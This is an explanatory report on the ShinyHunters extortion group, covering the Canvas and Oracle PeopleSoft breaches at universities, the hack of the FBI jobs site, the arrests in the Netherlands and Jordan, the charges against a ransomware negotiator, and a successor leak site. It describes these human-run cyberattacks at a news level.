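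An audit by a school district probably wouldn't have found the flaws in Canvas. Even a professional review can miss one unsafe input field, and a small district has neither the experts nor the bargaining power to demand more. A state or a large group of universities is better placed; Virginia, which buys for 1.4 million people, could ask for independent test results, prompt deletion of old accounts and compensation after a breach. Yet its education department says each school division is "solely responsible for administering and operating" its own version of Canvas, which leaves much of the work to divisions that are less able to do it than the state.

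Making Instructure pay wouldn't fully protect schools from the cost, because the company would probably try to recover some of it through higher prices. A settlement of $10 per person would equal more than three years of what Virginia pays for each user. Still, prices that include the risk would reflect the true cost of the service better than low prices that leave students with the losses.

The outage is different because schools, which can't inspect Instructure's code, could still have reduced the harm by keeping a second copy of their readings and class lists. Damon Linker, the University of Pennsylvania professor, told Treisman that most students don't have their readings printed out or saved on their laptops, so they lose everything when Canvas goes down. Instructure should pay for the stolen data and the seven hours it kept Canvas offline. It is harder to hold the company responsible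 for all the extra days that some schools kept Canvas blocked, although its false all-clear on 6 May gave them good reason to be cautious.

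## The group's later attacks and the arrests

About two weeks after its agreement with Instructure, ShinyHunters attacked universities again, exploiting a flaw in PeopleSoft from 27 May to 9 June 2026. Many universities use PeopleSoft, a family of Oracle programs, to manage student records, payroll and financial aid. *Colleges hit in cyberattack by group behind Canvas breach, Google says* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that the hackers may have got into the systems of more than 100 organisations, most of them in the United States. According to Google and Mandiant, which investigated the campaign, 68% of these organisations were in higher education.

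The flaw was a zero-day, so PeopleSoft's users had no patch until Oracle released one on 10 June. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity because an attacker could take over a system remotely without logging in, according to *ShinyHunters targets Oracle PeopleSoft at 100-plus universities and colleges* (2026) by RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas. Exploiting it didn't require anyone at the university to do anything, whereas the Canvas hackers had waited three days in April for an employee to open their support ticket.

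In late May, universities began receiving emails from someone who claimed to have their student, staff and financial records. The University of Nottingham confirmed that the hackers had accessed "a significant amount of data" in its student record system. ShinyHunters said it had already published data from many other victims, RSOC reported. Victims outside education included the carmaker Nissan, which disclosed a theft of employee data linked to the Oracle flaw, Infosecurity Magazine reported at the end of June.

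### How PeopleSoft differed from Canvas

Instructure runs Canvas for thousands of schools, but each university has its own PeopleSoft system, either on its own servers or with a cloud provider. The hackers could use the same flaw everywhere, but they had to break into each system separately. This probably helps explain why they reached about a hundred organisations instead of thousands. A university that found intruders could take its PeopleSoft system offline without affecting anyone else.

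Separate systems are harder to repair, though. Instructure could fix Canvas once for every customer, but Oracle had to publish a patch and wait for each organisation to install it. A large university may have customised PeopleSoft heavily and want to test a patch before using it on the payroll system. RSOC told its members that this patch couldn't wait for their usual maintenance dates, and that they shouldn't assume a company they paid to run PeopleSoft had already installed it.

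The extortion also differed because no single company held all the PeopleSoft data. Instructure had made one agreement meant to cover every school, but each PeopleSoft victim had to decide for itself whether to negotiate, and a university that refused risked only its own records.

Those records were more sensitive than the account details taken from Canvas. According to RSOC, PeopleSoft systems at Texas universities hold Social Security numbers, financial and employment records, and information about healthcare benefits. The hackers may not have copied all of this from every victim. As in the PowerSchool breach, though, anyone whose Social Security number they copied faced a greater risk of identity theft than Canvas users did. Payroll systems, however, have no obvious equivalent to the private messages taken from Canvas.

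### The return in September

Mandiant had told organisations in June how to protect themselves if they couldn't install Oracle's patch at once, including by adding rules to their web application firewalls. By September the hackers had learned to disguise their requests to get past these rules, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

On 25 September Mandiant warned that ShinyHunters was again exploiting the flaw on a large scale. The group was targeting organisations that had followed the temporary advice but not installed the patch, Greig (2026) reported in *ShinyHunters exploiting workarounds for Oracle PeopleSoft bug, Mandiant warns*. Mandiant found traces of the hackers on dozens of systems around the world, in higher education, healthcare, transport, agriculture and government. In some cases they had gained full control of the computer that PeopleSoft ran on.

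The hackers had also returned to Canvas in May by getting around an earlier repair. Canvas's customers depended on Instructure to find the second flaw, but PeopleSoft's users had been able to install a complete fix for more than three months. Mandiant's rules were useful in June, when there was no other protection. They could not replace the patch, because they left the flaw in place and blocked only the forms of attack that Mandiant had anticipated.

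### The FBI's jobs site

On 22 September, visitors to FBIjobs.gov, the FBI's recruitment website, found a banner saying that ShinyHunters had seized it. The hackers said they held very sensitive data on almost all FBI agents and on job applicants. They gave the bureau a week to correct or remove its May notice about the group, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

ShinyHunters stole agents' home addresses in the attack, which it called retaliation for that notice. It objected to the FBI's statements that the group exaggerated what it had stolen, harassed victims' families and arranged false emergency calls to their homes. It also denied belonging to "The Com", a loose international network of mostly young, English-speaking cybercriminals. Muncaster (2026), in *ShinyHunters Claims FBI Hack Via PeopleSoft Zero Day*, reported that the group seemed to want a correction, not money.

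Much of what circulated about the breach came from the hackers.

| | What ShinyHunters claimed | What the FBI said |
|---|---|---|
| The intrusion | It had compromised the FBI | It confirmed a hack of the jobs site, on a platform run by an outside vendor |
| People affected | Almost all agents, plus job applicants | It announced no number; a staff memo assumed that all employees were affected |
| Amount of data | 2 to 3 terabytes | It does not appear to have confirmed an amount |
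| Way in | A new flaw in PeopleSoft | The vendor had not installed a security update |

In the memo, which the New York Times obtained, senior officials told staff they were "operating under the premise" that the hackers were taking every employee's personal information. This assumption was a sensible precaution given the risk to people's safety, but it was not the result of an investigation.

Part of the claim has better evidence. Greig reports that several news organisations examined samples covering about 5,000 people and confirmed that the data was genuine. The samples included medical records and information about secretive units. So the hackers had sensitive data on thousands of FBI staff, whether or not they had it on nearly all of them.

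Muncaster attributed the figure of 2 to 3 terabytes to an FBI spokesperson, probably by mistake. 24tv.ua's *За гучним зламом ФБР і викраденням даних агентів стояв канадець*, a Ukrainian article based largely on BleepingComputer's reporting, attributes it to the hackers, and the FBI was still investigating when the figure first appeared.

The group's claim to have used a new flaw is also doubtful. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the hackers said they had used the one Oracle patched in June. That would fit the FBI's explanation that its vendor had missed an update, and Mandiant's finding that the group was attacking unpatched systems that same month. *Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the bureau removed a contractor from the work for failing to install the patch. If these reports are right, the vendor could have prevented the breach by installing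 a patch that was three months old.

The hackers also gave a motive for the June campaign. Steve Povolny, of the security company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the group said it had originally been after an FBI PeopleSoft server but had failed to get in. He concluded that the universities were "collateral damage". The dates are consistent with this, because the campaign began 12 days after the FBI's notice. But the hackers also sent the universities ransom demands, so they were at least willing to profit from them, and a group that has just embarrassed the FBI has an obvious reason to say that the FBI was its target all along.

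A struggle for control of the group may explain the September attack better than the notice does. Dutch police had arrested a suspected leader a week before the banner appeared. According to KrebsOnSecurity's sources, a teenage hacker in Jordan then took over and abandoned the group's more cautious habits, attacking the FBI and the Russian ransomware gang Cl0p. The banner showed a Pokémon character whose name the Dutch suspect had once used as an alias. The sources thought the teenager had probably included it to put the blame on the suspect.

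As the deadline approached, ShinyHunters changed its story again. It called the episode a marketing campaign and promised never to publish the FBI's data, according to Cybernews' *ShinyHunters insists it is “fine” after FBI arrests alleged leader*. The FBI can't verify that promise any more easily than Instructure could verify the one it received.

### The arrests in the Netherlands and Jordan

Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old man from Amsterdam on 15 September and announced it two weeks later. They suspect him of "playing a role" in ShinyHunters, while the FBI's director, Kash Patel, called him one of its alleged leaders. The police seized data storage devices. On 29 September, a court in Rotterdam ordered that he stay in custody for another 90 days.

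The police also suspect the man of trying to arrange two murders. They based this on information from his laptop and said it was unrelated to the ShinyHunters investigation, according to the Associated Press. KrebsOnSecurity found no sign that anyone had carried out the alleged orders.

The police didn't name the suspect. KrebsOnSecurity identified him as a man whom a Dutch court had convicted of data theft and extortion in 2023. He left prison in December 2025 and then worked as a security specialist for a Dutch company. On 9 September, six days before his arrest, he told KrebsOnSecurity that he was trying to turn his life around and make amends to his earlier victims. His record is a reason for investigators to look at him, but it isn't evidence that he took part in any of the 2026 attacks.

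ShinyHunters denied that he was a member. "That individual has no association with us. Frankly, we are laughing," the group told Cybernews. The group had good reason to deny it even if he was a member, because it was still negotiating with companies that might stop taking its threats seriously if its leader was in jail. In the same period, it published a statement insisting that its operations were fine and warning those companies that their data was still at risk.

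But ShinyHunters doesn't always disown suspects. When Dutch police published a recording of the caller who had tricked an employee of the phone company Odido in February, the group said the caller was a member and promised to pay for a lawyer. It may have denied the later suspect because he was an outsider, or because his rivals had taken over the group and were glad to be rid of him. Several groups of hackers have used the ShinyHunters name, so one of them might truthfully say it had never worked with him.

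Muncaster's October article says the Dutch police arrested him in connection with the FBI breach. That is probably wrong, because he had been in custody for a week when the banner appeared, and the police statement didn't mention the FBI. He could still have helped with an earlier stage of the breach, since nobody has said publicly when the hackers first got into the jobs site.

Jordanian authorities detained a suspect, reportedly aged 17, on 29 September. According to MeriTalk, two sources told Reuters that the teenager was helping the FBI and other agencies find more members of the group. Neither country appears to have announced charges. The sources who described the power struggle believe the teenager won it, which would mean the suspect had led the group for about two weeks before being detained.

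### The negotiator

FBI agents arrested Edward Dubrovsky in Pennsylvania on 8 October. Dubrovsky, a 54-year-old Canadian, advises companies on dealing with extortionists and had come for a conference on cyber insurance, according to a source quoted in KrebsOnSecurity's *FBI Arrests Executive at Ransomware Negotiation Firm* (2026). He had published a book on the subject two weeks earlier. In April 2025 he had been due to appear on two panels with FBI agents.

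A negotiator talks to the hackers on the victim's behalf and may check whether they have the data, delay them, and bargain down the price. To do this well, the negotiator usually has to know how much the victim could pay and how badly it wants to avoid a leak. A negotiator who secretly worked with the hackers could pass this information to them, and the victim would have no easy way of finding out.

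Prosecutors have charged Dubrovsky with conspiring to threaten the confidentiality of information in order to extort money, and with extortion and conspiracy under the Hobbs Act, a federal law that covers extortion affecting trade between states. The case is in the Eastern District of Texas, where the FBI has concentrated its ShinyHunters investigation, according to KrebsOnSecurity's sources. A judge in Philadelphia ordered Dubrovsky held in custody and sent him to Texas for a hearing. He had not entered a plea by 11 October, according to *Cyber Extortion Expert Charged With Cyber Extortion Amid FBI Website Hack Manhunt* (Torpey, 2026).

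The complaint against Dubrovsky is sealed, so the detailed allegations are not public. Torpey reported that the public filings don't mention ShinyHunters or the FBI breach. Dubrovsky's reported connection to them is based on unnamed officials and the timing. Two people with knowledge of the case told the New York Times that the authorities see him as a principal conspirator in the FBI breach, but Politico found it unclear whether he was connected to it at all.

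The FBI has come close to confirming a link between Dubrovsky and the group. On 9 October Patel announced the arrest of a suspected ShinyHunters co-conspirator without naming the person. When Reuters asked about Dubrovsky, the FBI pointed to that announcement and wouldn't say more, according to Satter and Vicens in *Canadian ransomware negotiator arrested amid FBI hacker crackdown*. That response suggests Patel meant Dubrovsky, but it doesn't show what the government thinks he did.

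The most detailed allegations come from a single anonymous source, and no court has tested them. The source told KrebsOnSecurity that the Dutch suspect had often exchanged messages with Dubrovsky and with at least one executive at a large American consulting firm. The executives supposedly often knew about new victims before the victims did. The source also said that Dubrovsky knew the hackers had taken the FBI's data and didn't warn the bureau. The police reportedly arrested the Dutch suspect while he was logged in to the messaging service Signal, which would explain how investigators could read the conversations.

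Two sources also told KrebsOnSecurity that the FBI believes at least one executive at an American firm helped run Shinywire, the website used to press victims to pay. KrebsOnSecurity didn't name anyone because prosecutors had not brought charges. More charges against people in the negotiation business may follow, but none appears to have become public by early December.

### What the FBI's totals mean

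The FBI gave its first broad estimate of the damage when it announced the Dutch arrest. Brett Leatherman, who runs its cyber division, said the suspect and his co-conspirators had allegedly breached more than 140 organisations and taken at least $70 million in extortion payments "since last year", according to GamesRadar+'s *Police arrest "one of the alleged leaders" of group behind Rockstar hack*.

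KrebsOnSecurity gave the $70 million as the total for 2026 alone, but Leatherman's statement also covered 2025. The group therefore made less per month, on average, than KrebsOnSecurity's report implies.

The $70 million works out to $500,000 for each of the 140 organisations breached. Some of them, including the University of Pennsylvania, paid nothing, so this isn't the typical ransom. The FBI hasn't said how many paid. The average payment would be $1 million if half of them did, and $5 million if only one in ten did. A few very large payments could also account for most of the money.

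The FBI's figure of 140 organisations is surprisingly low. The June campaign alone may have reached more than 100, and the hackers claimed to have stolen data from 760 companies in their attacks on Salesforce customers. Counting every school that lost data from Canvas would probably bring the total into the thousands, so the FBI presumably counted Instructure as a single victim or left it out.

The rest of the gap has two likely explanations. The FBI may have counted only breaches it could confirm, whereas Google's PeopleSoft figure covered organisations the hackers had potentially entered. Leatherman was also describing one suspect and his alleged associates, who may not include everybody using the ShinyHunters name. Both of his numbers are minimums, and they are allegations that the FBI hasn't yet had to prove in court.

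### No public charge over Canvas

Nobody appears to have been publicly charged specifically over Canvas. The Dutch police described their suspect's role in the group only in general terms, and no charges in Jordan have been publicly reported. Nothing made public connects Dubrovsky with Instructure, Canvas or the May agreement. Some articles about the arrests mention Canvas, but only in lists of the group's past targets.

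The investigation has moved quickly since September, probably because the hackers attacked the FBI. The Canvas case may take longer, because prosecutors would have to show who sent the support ticket, used the employee's session or changed the login pages, and membership of ShinyHunters wouldn't prove this. They may also charge people with a wider conspiracy and refer to the victims by number, as they did with PowerSchool in the case against Matthew Lane. Instructure's customers might then have trouble telling whether a charge concerned them.

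### After the arrests

The ShinyHunters leak site went offline after the arrests in September, according to Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* (2026). 24tv.ua reported in October that a new leak site had replaced it, although the group's main spokesperson had stopped answering messages. Shinywire stayed online until 16 October.

At least one crew that had supplied the group with victims continued operating. Okta, whose login software many employers use, has tracked this crew since March. The crew phones employees and directs them to a fake copy of their company's login page. Until September, its targets appeared on the ShinyHunters site one to 28 days after the crew registered a web address to use against them. The crew kept registering addresses in October and early November, when it seemed to have nowhere to publish what it stole.

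On 16 November a leak site called Inception appeared. It listed organisations that the crew had been preparing to attack six to 19 days earlier. Okta thinks the crew has very likely changed allegiance, but doesn't claim that the crew runs the new site. Within five days Inception claimed to have breached AMD, PepsiCo, the insurer Cigna and several other large companies. The security firm ReversingLabs, which also linked the site to the phone calls, said nobody had verified these claims.

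The arrests seem to have damaged the ShinyHunters name, but they were much less effective against people who could take the same methods to another site. Nothing links the Inception crew to the attack on Canvas, which didn't depend on a phone call. Help Net Security names no school or university among Inception's first claimed victims.
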